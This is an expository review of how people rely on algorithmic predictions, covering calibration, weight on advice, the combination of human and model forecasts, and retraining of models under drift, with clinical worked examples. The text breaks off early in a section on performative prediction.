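# Human reliance on algorithmic predictions and the calibration of joint human-machine decisions

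## What reliance and calibration mean

Reliance on an algorithmic prediction is the degree to which a person's decision follows a number or label that a computer model produces to predict something not yet known. Doctors, judges, social workers and sales planners all see such predictions when they make decisions. Statisticians have mostly studied how good the predictions are, while psychologists and engineers have studied what people do with them. The two groups share some terms, especially "calibration", but do not always mean the same thing by them.

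A surgeon operating on a woman with an ovarian tumour has to choose between a conservative operation and a more extensive one, which the patient needs only if the tumour is malignant. A statistical model called ADNEX estimates the probability of malignancy before surgery. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses ADNEX as its running example and gives 10% as a common threshold for the extensive operation. A surgeon who uses that threshold accepts up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for every necessary one. Clinicians from different countries would use thresholds as low as 5% or as high as 40%, so the same prediction can lead to different operations depending on the surgeon.

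The probability from ADNEX is the machine prediction, and it becomes advice once the surgeon sees it before deciding. The decision is the choice of operation. The outcome is what the tumour turns out to be when a pathologist examines the tissue. This correct answer is the ground truth, whether or not anyone writes it down. The recorded label is the answer in the hospital's file, which later serves as training data. Here the label and the truth will nearly always agree. They can differ when nobody operates, because there is no tissue to examine and the label may be a doctor's own judgement.

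### Calibration, discrimination and accuracy

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 10 in 100 women assigned a 10% probability of cancer have it. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to women with cancer than to women without. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen woman with cancer has a higher score than a randomly chosen woman without. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect discrimination. Among 894 women, 434 of them with malignant tumours, ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUROC, because the women's ranking would stay the same. But no probability could then exceed 1%, so no woman would reach the 10% threshold.

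Accuracy, the share of yes-or-no answers that are right, depends on a cut-off as well as on the probabilities. A forecaster who always states the base rate can be calibrated and accurate without being able to tell one case from another. Suppose 5 in 100 patients have a disease and the forecaster gives every patient a 5% chance of having it. The forecasts are calibrated because 5% of the patients who received them are ill. With a cut-off at 50%, the forecaster answers "no" every time and is right in 95 cases out of 100. But the AUROC is 0.5, and the forecasts don't help a doctor decide which patients to treat.

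The Brier score puts calibration and discrimination into one number:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecaster who gives every patient the 5% base rate scores 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.048, which looks excellent only because the disease is rare. Among the ADNEX patients, about half of whom had cancer, the same strategy would score about 0.25. A Brier score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score from predicting the base rate for the same cases.

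Two models can discriminate about equally well and still select very different numbers of people for treatment if one is poorly calibrated. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, two British models that estimate the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. When researchers tested them on two million patients, their AUROCs were almost identical, at 0.771 and 0.776 respectively, but NICE Framingham overestimated the risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, nearly twice the 110 that the well-calibrated QRISK2 would have selected.

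Standards of calibration also vary in strictness. The loosest requires the average predicted risk to match the overall event rate. A stricter one, which is the ordinary sense of the word, requires predictions to match observed frequencies at each level of stated risk. The base-rate forecaster meets both standards but not "strong" calibration, which requires the right probability for every combination of patient characteristics. Van Calster and colleagues call strong calibration a utopian goal and advise against pursuing it.

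### Reliance and trust

A risk score affects a patient only if someone acts on it. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley supplied much of the vocabulary for describing how people use such tools, though they were writing about automation in general. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse of automation. Abuse is the automation of a task by designers and managers without regard for how it affects the people who work with the machine.

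They traced much disuse to false alarms, and the false alarms to designers who had not considered the base rate. For example, if a fault is present in 1 of 1,000 checks, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds in 1% of the faultless cases, the operator hears about ten false alarms for each true one. It is understandable if the operator then starts to ignore the alarm.

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. People who trust automation expect it to help them reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and they have something to lose. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. Operators who trust an automatic controller may still not use it, because they have no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Conversely, a doctor with a full waiting room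 may follow a score that she doubts. A questionnaire about trust is therefore weak evidence of how people will decide.

Lee and See also use the word "calibration" to mean the match between a person's trust and the machine's real capability. Too much trust can lead to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, for example, did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Too little trust can lead to disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers. This differs from the calibration of forecasts, because a person can have well-calibrated trust in a badly calibrated model. For example, a surgeon may know that a certain score is twice as high as it should be, and halve it.

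Trust can be right on average and still be of little use. Lee and See therefore add resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Someone who trusts a model moderately on easy and hard cases alike is much like the forecaster who always states the base rate.

To study reliance, researchers need a way to count it. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) measured misuse as the rate of human error when the automated aid was wrong, and disuse as the rate when the aid was right. In their task, spotting a camouflaged soldier in a photograph, the rates were 27% for misuse and 13% for disuse. This measure can overstate misuse, because a soldier the aid misses may also be hard for a human to see, and some of the errors would then have happened without any aid. The same report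 also discusses automation bias, a term Mosier and Skitka introduced in the 1990s for the habit of letting an automated cue replace one's own search for information. The term describes how a person reaches an answer, which may well be right.

What the advice changed can only come out if one knows what the person would have answered without it. Many experiments therefore ask for a first estimate, show the advice, and ask for a final estimate. For numerical judgements this gives the weight on advice:

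weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A surgeon first puts the probability of malignancy at 20%, then sees a model's score of 60% and settles on 30%. She has moved 10 of a possible 40 points toward the advice, which gives a weight of 0.25. The weight is 0 if she ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it. It is negative if she moves away from the advice, exceeds 1 if she overshoots it, and is undefined if the advice equals her first estimate. The weight measures how much she moved but doesn't show whether she should have. A weight of 0.25 is too low if the model is far better than she is and too high if it is far worse.

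Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, criticize the design in which people answer before seeing the machine's advice. They observe that many real decisions don't include this step, and that people may cling to a first guess once they have committed to it. They study the case in which the advice is there from the start.

### Seventy right answers in a hundred

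In a yes-or-no task, a person cannot move partway toward the advice, so one measures reliance by counting the cases in which they follow it. Suppose the advice is right in 70 cases out of 100. The person either follows it or gives the opposite answer, so they decide correctly by following it in those 70 cases and overriding it in the other 30.

| Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Cases followed in all | Right by following | Right by overriding | Right decisions |
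|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80 | 56 | 6 | 62 |
| 95% | 95% | 95 | 66.5 | 1.5 | 68 |
| 100% | 100% | 100 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| 90% | 50% | 78 | 63 | 15 | 78 |

A person who follows 80% of the advice, good and bad alike, gets 62 right. Raising that to 95% across the board brings 68, a gain of six decisions by someone who is no better at telling when the advice is wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues give the general rule. If the advice is right with probability p and the person follows a share A of it without being able to tell right from wrong, then

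share of right decisions = (1 − p) + (2p − 1) × A

When p is 0.7, each 10-point increase in how often a person follows the machine adds four correct decisions, up to a maximum of 70, the machine's own score, when the person always follows it. The person in the last row gets more than 70 right while following the machine in slightly fewer cases than the person in the first row (78 against 80). The 16-decision difference between them comes entirely from which cases they follow.

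The rule implies that reliance should not simply match reliability. Someone who knows that the advice is right 70% of the time, and so follows a random 70% of it, gets 58 right, fewer than anyone in the table.

Over-reliance means following wrong advice where the person could have decided better. Under-reliance means rejecting right advice and deciding worse because of it. The person with 78 right decisions does some of both. She rejects 7 pieces of right advice and follows 15 pieces of wrong advice, which count as over-reliance in the cases she would have got right alone. Schoeffer and colleagues mostly apply the words to totals. They say a person over-relies when the share of advice followed exceeds the machine's accuracy, and under-relies when it falls short. By that standard, the person with 78 right decisions over-relies, because she follows 78% of the advice and the machine is right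 70% of the time. The random follower with 58 right decisions does neither, despite following 21 pieces of wrong advice and rejecting 21 pieces of right advice. Totals are easier to obtain because they don't require knowing what the person would have decided alone, but the case-by-case definition is better for judging whether someone relies well.

Complementarity means that joint decisions are better than those of either the person or the machine alone. Schoeffer and colleagues require only that they be better than the machine's, so 78 correct joint decisions against the machine's 70 would qualify. But if the same person would have made 80 correct decisions without help, the advice led to two fewer correct decisions, and comparing the joint result only with the machine's would not reveal that loss. A study can't rule out such a loss without measuring how well people decide unaided.

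Following too little of the advice also limits what good judgement can achieve. If the advice is 70% accurate, a person who follows less than 40% of it must be less accurate than the machine, even if every piece of advice she follows is right, because she rejects too many correct answers. If the advice is 90% accurate, the minimum rises to 80%, because a more accurate machine leaves fewer errors for her to correct and more right answers for her to reject by mistake.

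Accuracy alone does not show which of these has happened. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine people who follow the 70% accurate advice in half of 100 cases, chosen at random, and get 50 right. They then imagine adding one of two kinds of explanation to the advice. With the first, people follow the advice in only 30 cases, all of them ones where it is right, and override the rest. With the second, they follow it in 90 cases, including all 30 where it is wrong, and override it in 10 where it is right. Both groups now get 60 right. An experimenter who recorded only the score would call the explanations equally good, though the first group has learned to recognise sound advice and the second has only become more compliant.

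### When the model and the reliance both change

In use, both the machine and the person change, which all of this arithmetic ignores. Patients change, and hospitals adopt models built on data from different kinds of hospitals. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for coronary artery disease, developed at 18 European and American centres, whose risk estimates in Innsbruck were too high overall and too extreme until researchers refitted it to the local patients. Refitting a model on newer data is called retraining. People who use a model also come to rely on it more or less as they see it succeed and fail.

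Better predictions can lead to worse decisions if they also make people rely on the advice too much. Suppose retraining raises a model's advice from 70 right answers out of 100 to 75. The person using it got 78 right with the old advice, but the new advice impresses her so much that she follows 95% of it, whether right or wrong. Her score falls to 72.5.

A user's decisions may also affect the data used for the model's next update. If a high heart-risk score leads a doctor to treat a man who then stays healthy, the records will make the score look too high. This is called performative prediction, where using a prediction changes the data on which people later judge or retrain the model. If the recorded label is the human decision itself, a person who follows the model's advice 95% of the time produces labels that agree with the model 95% of the time, however many of those labels are wrong.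 Repeated retraining may reach a stable point, where another round changes neither the model nor the joint decisions, but those decisions need not be accurate. Do joint decisions improve when developers update a model while its users are changing how much they rely on it, and if the decisions stabilize, how good are they?

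## Mathematical results on combining human and machine predictions

A hospital can combine a surgeon's and a model's estimates for the same tumour in four ways. A computer can take a weighted average of the two, or pool them as separate pieces of evidence, which may give a probability outside the range between them. The hospital can also assign each case to whichever party is likely to do better on it, or show the surgeon the model's estimate as advice and let her override it. In the last arrangement, nobody designs the rule for combining the estimates, so the result depends on the surgeon's habits. Mathematical results give the best performance each arrangement could achieve and the conditions it needs.

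### Averaging two estimates

Suppose a sales planner and a model each estimate next month's demand for a product. Both are unbiased, which means that their errors average out to zero over many months. The planner's errors have standard deviation h, the model's have standard deviation m, and the correlation between them is ρ, which is positive if the two tend to be too high in the same months. If the combined estimate gives the planner a weight of w and the model a weight of 1 − w, then

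variance of the combined error = w²h² + (1 − w)²m² + 2w(1 − w)ρhm

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight for the planner and the variance that goes with it:

best w = (m² − ρhm) / (h² + m² − 2ρhm)

smallest variance = h²m²(1 − ρ²) / (h² + m² − 2ρhm)

Suppose the planner's typical error h is 2, the model's typical error m is 1, and the errors are uncorrelated. The best weight on the planner's forecast is then 0.2, which reduces the error variance from the model's 1 to 0.8. So the planner can improve the forecast even with twice the model's typical error. But any weight on the planner above 0.4 makes the combined forecast worse than the model's alone. A plain average, for example, has a variance of 1.25.

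If the planner sees the model's number after making her own estimate, her ideal weight on advice is therefore 0.8. If she moves only a quarter of the way toward the model's number, her variance is 2.31, which is much lower than the 4 she would have had alone but more than twice the model's. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* notes that many studies have found that aided people did better than unaided ones mainly because the machine was more accurate than they were, so people could have gained by always following it.

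Errors are often correlated, because the planner and the model use the same sales history and both miss events such as a strike. The planner's best weight reaches zero when ρ equals m/h, which is 0.5 here, so her estimate adds nothing even though it is unbiased. Above 0.5 her best weight is negative. At a correlation of 0.8 it is −1/3, and the variance is back down to 0.8. Her errors are then mostly in the same direction as the model's but larger, so the gap between the two estimates indicates which way the model has erred. A computer can apply the negative weight, but the planner would have to move her estimate past the model's, which few people would think of doing.

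The next table keeps the planner's standard deviation at 2 and improves the model.

| Model's standard deviation | Variance, model alone | Planner's best weight (uncorrelated errors) | Variance at best weight | Variance of plain average | Correlation at which planner adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.50 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.235 | 1.06 | 0.25 |
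| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.015 | 0.0615 | 1.02 | 0.125 |

As the model improves, the planner has less to add and can do more damage. If the model is as accurate as she is, combining their predictions with optimal weights halves the error variance. With the best model in the table, her prediction reduces the model's variance by only about 1.5%, and a plain average makes it 16 times as large. The highest correlation between their errors at which she still helps also falls. At a correlation of 0.3, she slightly improves a model with a standard deviation of 1, but she can improve one with a standard deviation of 0.5 only if her prediction gets a negative weight.

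### Pooling probabilities

An average of two probabilities always lies between them, which is wrong if they rest on separate evidence. Suppose half of all tumours are malignant, and the surgeon and the model each give this one an 80% chance, or odds of 4 to 1. If their evidence is independent among malignant tumours and among benign ones, Bayes' rule gives

combined odds = surgeon's odds × model's odds / base-rate odds

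A doctor and a model each start with even odds that a patient has a disease, and each revises the probability to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If their evidence is independent given the patient's true condition, the combined odds are 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If they both looked at the same shadow on the same scan, the combined probability is still 80%. Pooling two probabilities properly therefore requires knowing how much the evidence overlaps.

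*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) presents a pooling model that estimates from data how much human and machine judgments overlap. The study collected 28,997 classifications from 145 people, who sorted noisy photographs into 16 classes such as "bear" and "oven" and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks classified the same photographs and gave a probability for every class. The model assumes that the person and the network each have a hidden score for every class, and that their scores are correlated. It estimates this correlation and the accuracy of each from photographs with known answers, then infers the answers for the rest.

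They use "complementarity" in an unusual sense. A person and a machine are complementary if the pair does better than two people and also better than two machines. This is the comparison that matters to a hospital deciding between a second doctor and a model. In their analysis a pair's accuracy rises with a quantity r, where

r² = (a² + b² − 2ρab) / (1 − ρ²)

Here a and b are the two members' abilities to give the right class a higher score than the wrong ones, relative to the noise in their scores. The expression is the inverse of the smallest variance above, with a and b in place of 1/h and 1/m, so correlation has the same effect. As correlation increases, the pair's accuracy falls until the correlation equals the ratio of the weaker member's ability to the stronger's, and then accuracy rises.

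The correlation between people and machines was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between people and 0.65 to 0.75 between machines. Steyvers and colleagues used 0.33, 0.62 and 0.71 for these correlations in their theoretical predictions. With those values in the formula, a machine with at least 79% of a person's ability is a better partner for that person than a second person. A person with at least 72% of a machine's ability is a better partner for that machine than a second, equally good machine. So a model that is worse than a doctor may help her more than a colleague would, though not if it is much worse. AlexNet, the weakest of the networks, was not always a better partner than a second person.

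Confidence ratings helped too. On the noisiest photographs, the person-machine pairs were right 74.8% of the time when the pooling model used both sides' confidence and corrected for each side's habitual mistakes, and 63.6% of the time when it used neither side's confidence and made no corrections. But the participants never saw the machines' answers, and a computer combined the two. The experiment therefore measured how much useful information the two sides had between them, and people combining the answers themselves might not use all of it. The networks are also old, and a person of the same ability would have less to add to better ones.

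### Different strengths on different cases

Average error rates for a human and an algorithm don't show on which cases the less accurate of the two does better. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) therefore divides cases into types and gives the human and the algorithm an error rate on each type. In the paper's example, half the patients are of type 1 and half are of type 2, and doctors grade the severity of their disease on a scale from 0 to 5. The doctors are off by 0.75 grades on average, and an algorithm is off by 0.5.

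| Doctor's error, type 1 / type 2 | Algorithm's error, type 1 / type 2 | Weight on doctor, type 1 / type 2 | Average joint error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.35 / 0.65 | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.79 |
| 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.35 / 0.65 | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.53 |
| 1.15 / 0.35 | 0.20 / 0.80 | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.45 |

In the top row the doctors trust themselves where they are worse and the algorithm where it is worse, and end up with a larger error than either party alone. In the middle row they lean the right way but still do worse than the algorithm. In the bottom row they use the same weights and beat both, because the two parties' strengths differ more. The general condition is simple, since

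joint error − algorithm's error = average of [weight on doctor × (doctor's error − algorithm's error)]

The joint decision can beat the algorithm only if this average is negative, so the doctors' weight must fall mostly on patients for whom they do better than the algorithm. The average can't be negative if the algorithm is at least as good as the doctors on every type of patient. If the weight is the same for every patient, the joint decision can't beat both the doctors and the algorithm.

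That last result seems to contradict the sales planner example, in which a constant weight of 0.2 produced better predictions than either the planner or the model alone. The results differ because Donahue and colleagues assume that on each type of case the joint error lies between the doctor's and the algorithm's. This rules out errors that cancel. If the planner is 3 units too high and the model 3 too low, their average is exactly right, while either prediction alone is off by 3. Their framework therefore suits yes-or-no decisions, or people who pick one answer or the other, better than it suits numerical estimates.

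The doctor and the algorithm can also find the same cases hard. In an example from Donahue and colleagues, both do worse on type 1. The doctor's error is 1.48 on type 1 and 0.02 on type 2, while the algorithm's is 0.53 on type 1 and 0.47 on type 2. With the weights from the bottom row, the joint error is again 0.45.

Handing each case to one party means setting every weight to 0 or 1. If the hospital knew which party was better on each type and assigned cases accordingly, the joint error would be 0.425 in the top two rows and 0.275 in the bottom row. The doctors in the middle row could therefore have beaten the algorithm, but failed to because they gave some weight to the worse answer each time. Assigning cases this way can beat both parties only if some patients are left to the doctor, and those patients gain nothing from the algorithm. Mixing the two answers can even harm them, as in the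 bottom row, where it raises the doctors' error on type 2 from 0.35 to 0.46.

### Why calibration does not say whom to follow

All of this assumes that somebody knows which forecaster is better on which cases. Two forecasters' probabilities may not reveal this, even if both are calibrated. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that following whichever forecaster is more confident can fail, and so can any other rule of the same kind.

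Peng and colleagues' theorem concerns yes-or-no predictions scored only as right or wrong. Each party gives a calibrated probability, and a fixed rule turns the two probabilities into an answer, using no other information and no chance. Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if, for every possible population of cases, it is at least as accurate as the less accurate party. The only rules that meet this very weak requirement always follow the same party, except when the other party is completely certain.

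Two imaginary hospitals illustrate the problem. In both, a surgeon and a model give 100 patients the same probabilities of cancer, and in both 56 patients have it.

| Surgeon | Model | Patients | With cancer, North Hospital | With cancer, South Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 30 | 30 | 24 |
| 80% | 40% | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 40% | 80% | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 40% | 40% | 50 | 22 | 16 |

The surgeon is calibrated at both of the probabilities she gives. Of the 40 patients to whom she gives an 80% chance of cancer, 32 have it, and of the 60 to whom she gives a 40% chance, 24 have it. The same is true of the model. Either of them would be right about 68 of the 100 patients by answering "yes" above 50% and "no" below it.

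A computer could combine the two probabilities by averaging them. When the surgeon and the model disagree, the average is 60%, so the answer is "yes". This rule gets 74 patients right at South Hospital, more than the surgeon or the model alone, but only 62 at North Hospital, fewer than either. Following whichever of the two is more confident gives the same answers. A more cautious rule, which answers "yes" only if both do, gets 74 right at North and 62 at South. The computer cannot identify the hospital from the probabilities.

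The proof generalizes this. If a rule doesn't always follow the surgeon, it goes against her at some pair of probabilities. One can then construct a population in which going against her is a mistake and the rule does no better than the model. If the rule doesn't always follow the model either, one can construct a second population in the same way, with the roles of surgeon and model swapped. On a mixture of the two populations, the rule does worse than both the surgeon and the model.

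Certainty is an exception because a calibrated forecaster who says 100% is always right, even when the other party disagrees. A calibrated forecaster who says 95% may be right far less often in those cases. Peng and colleagues suggest letting one party decide and the other override only obvious mistakes. This is safe if "obvious" means certain, but people who feel certain are sometimes wrong.

The theorem depends on measuring performance by counting right and wrong answers. Under squared error, a simple average of the human's and the machine's probabilities never scores worse than the worse of the two. At North Hospital, the surgeon and the model each have a Brier score of 0.208. Averaging their probabilities improves the score slightly, to 0.200, but gets six more patients wrong. A developer who checked only the Brier score would think that combining them had helped.

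Peng and colleagues identify two ways around the result. The first is to combine parties whose errors are independent. A majority vote of several fairly good judges then beats any one of them, as Condorcet showed for juries in 1785. But nobody can guarantee that a radiologist and a network err independently on the same X-ray. The second is to learn from past cases that record both predictions and the outcome. From such cases, North Hospital would soon see that disagreement there usually means no cancer. The pooling model of Steyvers and colleagues learned from records of this kind. "Learning to defer" systems also use them to train a model to choose which cases to hand to a person.

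### What experts can add

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, use such records to find the cases in which an expert's opinion is worth having. If two patients have identical X-rays and a doctor can still tell which of them is ill, she must know something that the X-ray doesn't contain. Identical X-rays hardly ever occur, so Alur and colleagues look for groups of patients who are alike to algorithms in a weaker sense. They start with a class of algorithms, for example all the models that a hospital could use, and divide the patients into groups within which no algorithm in the class has more than a slight relation to the outcome. Within each group they then predict the outcome from the expert's opinion alone. They prove that

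squared error using the expert + 4 × covariance² ≤ squared error of any algorithm in the class + 2α

The covariance is between the expert's predictions and the outcomes in that group, and α is the largest covariance within the group between the predictions of any algorithm in the class and the outcomes. Suppose half the patients in a group are ill, and no algorithm can tell which half. The lowest squared error an algorithm can achieve is then 0.25. If a doctor says "ill" for half of the patients and is right 70% of the time, her predictions have a covariance of 0.1 with the outcome, and using them lowers the error by 0.04, to 0.21. If her opinion is unrelated to the outcome, the method gives it no weight.

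They tried this on 500 chest X-rays and eight leading models for detecting a collapsed lung. Overall, three radiologists did about as well as the models. But for 148 patients, nearly 30% of the total, all eight models predicted a collapsed lung, so the models could not help separate the ill from the healthy within this group. One radiologist correctly identified 84.0% of the ill patients in the group and 42.9% of the healthy ones.

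The radiologist added real information, but the gain in accuracy was small. The reported percentages are consistent with 106 ill patients and 42 healthy ones. The models classified all of them as ill, so they were right 106 times. The radiologist cleared 18 of the healthy patients but missed 17 of the ill ones, so she was right 107 times. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed case. The correct answers also came from the majority vote of five other radiologists, so habits that radiologists share may have been counted as skill.

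In another task, people saw photographs of teams that had tried to solve an "escape the room" puzzle and guessed whether each team had succeeded. The algorithms had only 33 features extracted from each photograph, such as the group's size and age distribution. The most accurate of four groups of people was right 67.3% of the time, against 72.2% for an algorithm. But among teams that the algorithm rated about equally likely to succeed, people's guesses were still related to the outcome. Guesses from people who are less accurate on average than the algorithm can therefore still improve its predictions, if someone works out how to use them.

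### Advice that a person may override

When people can override a model, its accuracy matters only in the cases where they follow it. Alur and colleagues imagine one doctor who ignores a risk score for patients with high blood pressure and another who ignores it for patients aged 65 or over. The best model for the first doctor is the one most accurate for patients without high blood pressure, and the best for the second is the one most accurate for patients under 65, so the two doctors may need different models. If doctors ignore advice in arbitrary ways, no realistic amount of data is enough to suit them all. But if their habits follow simple rules that the developers can describe in advance, a single model can be nearly as good for each doctor as one made specially for that doctor.

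*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) defines a decision maker as rational if she never becomes less willing to act when her own confidence or the machine's goes up. For example, a rational doctor who would treat a patient when both are at 70% would also treat him when both are at 80%. The paper proves that in some situations no rational policy is optimal, even though the machine is perfectly calibrated and the doctor's own confidence is a sound guide to the outcome.

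Their smallest example has three confidence levels for the human and three for the machine. In the version below, each filled cell represents ten patients, and its entry is the number who would benefit from treatment.

| Doctor's own confidence | Machine says 40% | Machine says 50% | Machine says 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 of 10 | no patients | no patients |
| Medium | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | no patients |
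| High | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The machine is calibrated, since 12 of the 30 patients given 40% would benefit, as would 10 of the 20 given 50% and 8 of the 10 given 80%. The doctor's confidence is also sensible, since the share of patients who would benefit rises with it, from 20% to 50% to 60%. But when she is highly confident, she should treat patients given 40%, not treat those given 50%, and treat those given 80%. That policy leads to the right decision for 48 of the 60 patients. A rational doctor can get at most 42 right, and she has no reason to suspect that a better policy exists.

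The machine's 40% is an average over patients about whom the doctor's confidence varies widely. Among those about whom she is highly confident, the true figure is 80%. A better model doesn't necessarily remove this gap, because even if the machine gives the exact probability for the data it has, the doctor's confidence also reflects information missing from that data, such as how the patient reacts to touch.

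Calibrating the machine separately within each group defined by the doctor's own confidence fixes this. In the example, the machine would then report 80%, 20% and 80% for the three cells in the bottom row, and a doctor who treated every patient above 50% would get all 48 right. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that with this kind of calibration, some rational policy is always as good as any other, or nearly as good if the calibration is approximate. The doctor may still not find that policy. She also has to state her confidence before she sees the machine's advice, a step that Schoeffer and colleagues say many real decisions don't include. Calibrating the machine this way also requires enough past cases at each level of confidence.

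They looked for the problem in existing data on four tasks, in which 471 people judged paintings, incomes, sarcastic comments and photographs of cities. People's confidence rose with the machine's in all four, as the definition of rationality predicts. Aided people did better than the machine alone only in the cities task, where the machine's confidence was already almost perfectly aligned with theirs. The tasks can differ in many other ways, so this is only suggestive. Testing the repair requires changing the machine's confidence within a single task and checking whether people decide better.

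### Exchanging predictions until both agree

A doctor and a model could also take turns revising their estimates, each after learning the other's, rather than one advising the other once. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two people who start from the same prior beliefs and reason perfectly must have equal estimates if each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. In 2005 Scott Aaronson showed that two such people can come close to agreement after a limited number of messages. These assumptions don't hold for a doctor and a model, because no doctor reasons perfectly and the two have no shared prior.

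*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the assumption of perfect reasoning with a form of calibration. Every day a new case arrives. The model gives a probability, the doctor answers with her own, the model revises, and they continue until their numbers differ by no more than a margin ε. Then both learn the outcome. Each side's number must be right on average, given that number and the other side's last one. For example, across the days when the doctor has just said 30% and the model answers 60%, the event should happen 60% of the time. The forecasters in Peng and colleagues' theorem lack this property, because each is calibrated only with respect to its own predictions.

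Under this condition, each time one side replies to the other's number, the average squared error falls by the average squared gap between the two numbers. Each round in which they are still more than ε apart on a share δ of the days therefore cuts the average squared error over all days by at least δε². That error starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 0, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such rounds. Within that many rounds, the two sides come within ε of each other on all but a share δ of days, and their final numbers are more accurate than the ones they started with.

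Aaronson found the same limit for perfect reasoners. In the worst case, the two sides could need 1,000 rounds to agree within 10 percentage points on 90% of days, though a real exchange may end much sooner. If the doctor only names the treatment she prefers and the two sides need only agree on what to do, the limit is 1/(δε), or 100 rounds with the same values. Here ε measures how much benefit the patient might lose.

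The doctor and the model can also agree before they have shared all their useful information. Suppose each sees a different fair coin flip, and the event happens if the coins match. Both predict 50%, so they agree at once, and both are calibrated. Yet if they had shared what they saw, they could have predicted the event with certainty. The protocol guarantees an improvement on the first estimates whenever they differ, but it doesn't guarantee the best use of the information the two sides have.

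Developers can convert any model into one that meets the calibration condition, whoever uses it, but they can't do the same for the doctor. She has to revise her estimates so that they are right on average at every round, given the model's latest prediction. She can do this without knowing probability theory or having a correct prior. A doctor who always moves her estimate a quarter of the way towards the model's, whatever the model's record, will generally not meet the condition. She also needs many cases, with each outcome reported promptly and correctly, to learn how far to move her estimates.

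## Theory and simulation of models updated on outcomes

How people respond to a weather forecast doesn't affect whether it rains, so a developer can retrain a rain model on recorded weather to keep up with a changing climate. With a heart-risk score, the recorded outcomes also reflect what doctors did in response to the score.

### Retraining when forecasts don't affect outcomes

Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, used records from a hospital in Perth, Western Australia, to test retraining. Their model estimated the probability that the hospital would admit an emergency patient, using the information available when a nurse first assesses the patient. They trained it on 133,814 visits from 2016 and 2017, then ran it on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. Hospital staff never saw the forecasts,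 so the forecasts could not affect their admission decisions, as they might in real use.

| Average for 2018–2023 | Never retrained | Retrained every six months | Retrained every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.875 | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.047 | 0.026 | 0.028 |
| Brier score | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Error in beds needed per day | 7.42 | 4.02 | 4.48 |

Expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. For the model that was never retrained, it rose about fourfold, from 0.012 on the 2016–2017 data to 0.047. The model's AUROC improved from 0.860 to 0.875, so a hospital that monitored only discrimination would have seen no reason to retrain. Calibration matters more to bed planners because they add up the probabilities of all the patients in the department. With about 208 visits a day, forecasts that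 are on average 3.6 percentage points too high or too low misjudge demand by 7.4 beds.

Retraining slowed the decline in calibration but didn't stop it. The bed error grew over the six years even for the retrained models, and the worst quarter on every measure was in early 2022, during Western Australia's first major wave of COVID-19. Each round of retraining used all the earlier data, so recent changes had little weight. Retraining every three months was no better than retraining every six. These results come from one hospital, but they show the benefit a developer can expect when outcomes are recorded and the forecasts don't affect those outcomes.

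Few developers of clinical models report updating them. Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, reviewed 37 papers on 56 models in clinical use. Developers had updated seven of the models (13%) and had checked calibration during development for 32%. Some updates may have gone unpublished.

### When forecasts prompt action

A bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, use this example to introduce their general theory. They call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data its own use produces. A performatively optimal model has the lowest error of all models when each is judged on the data its own use produces.

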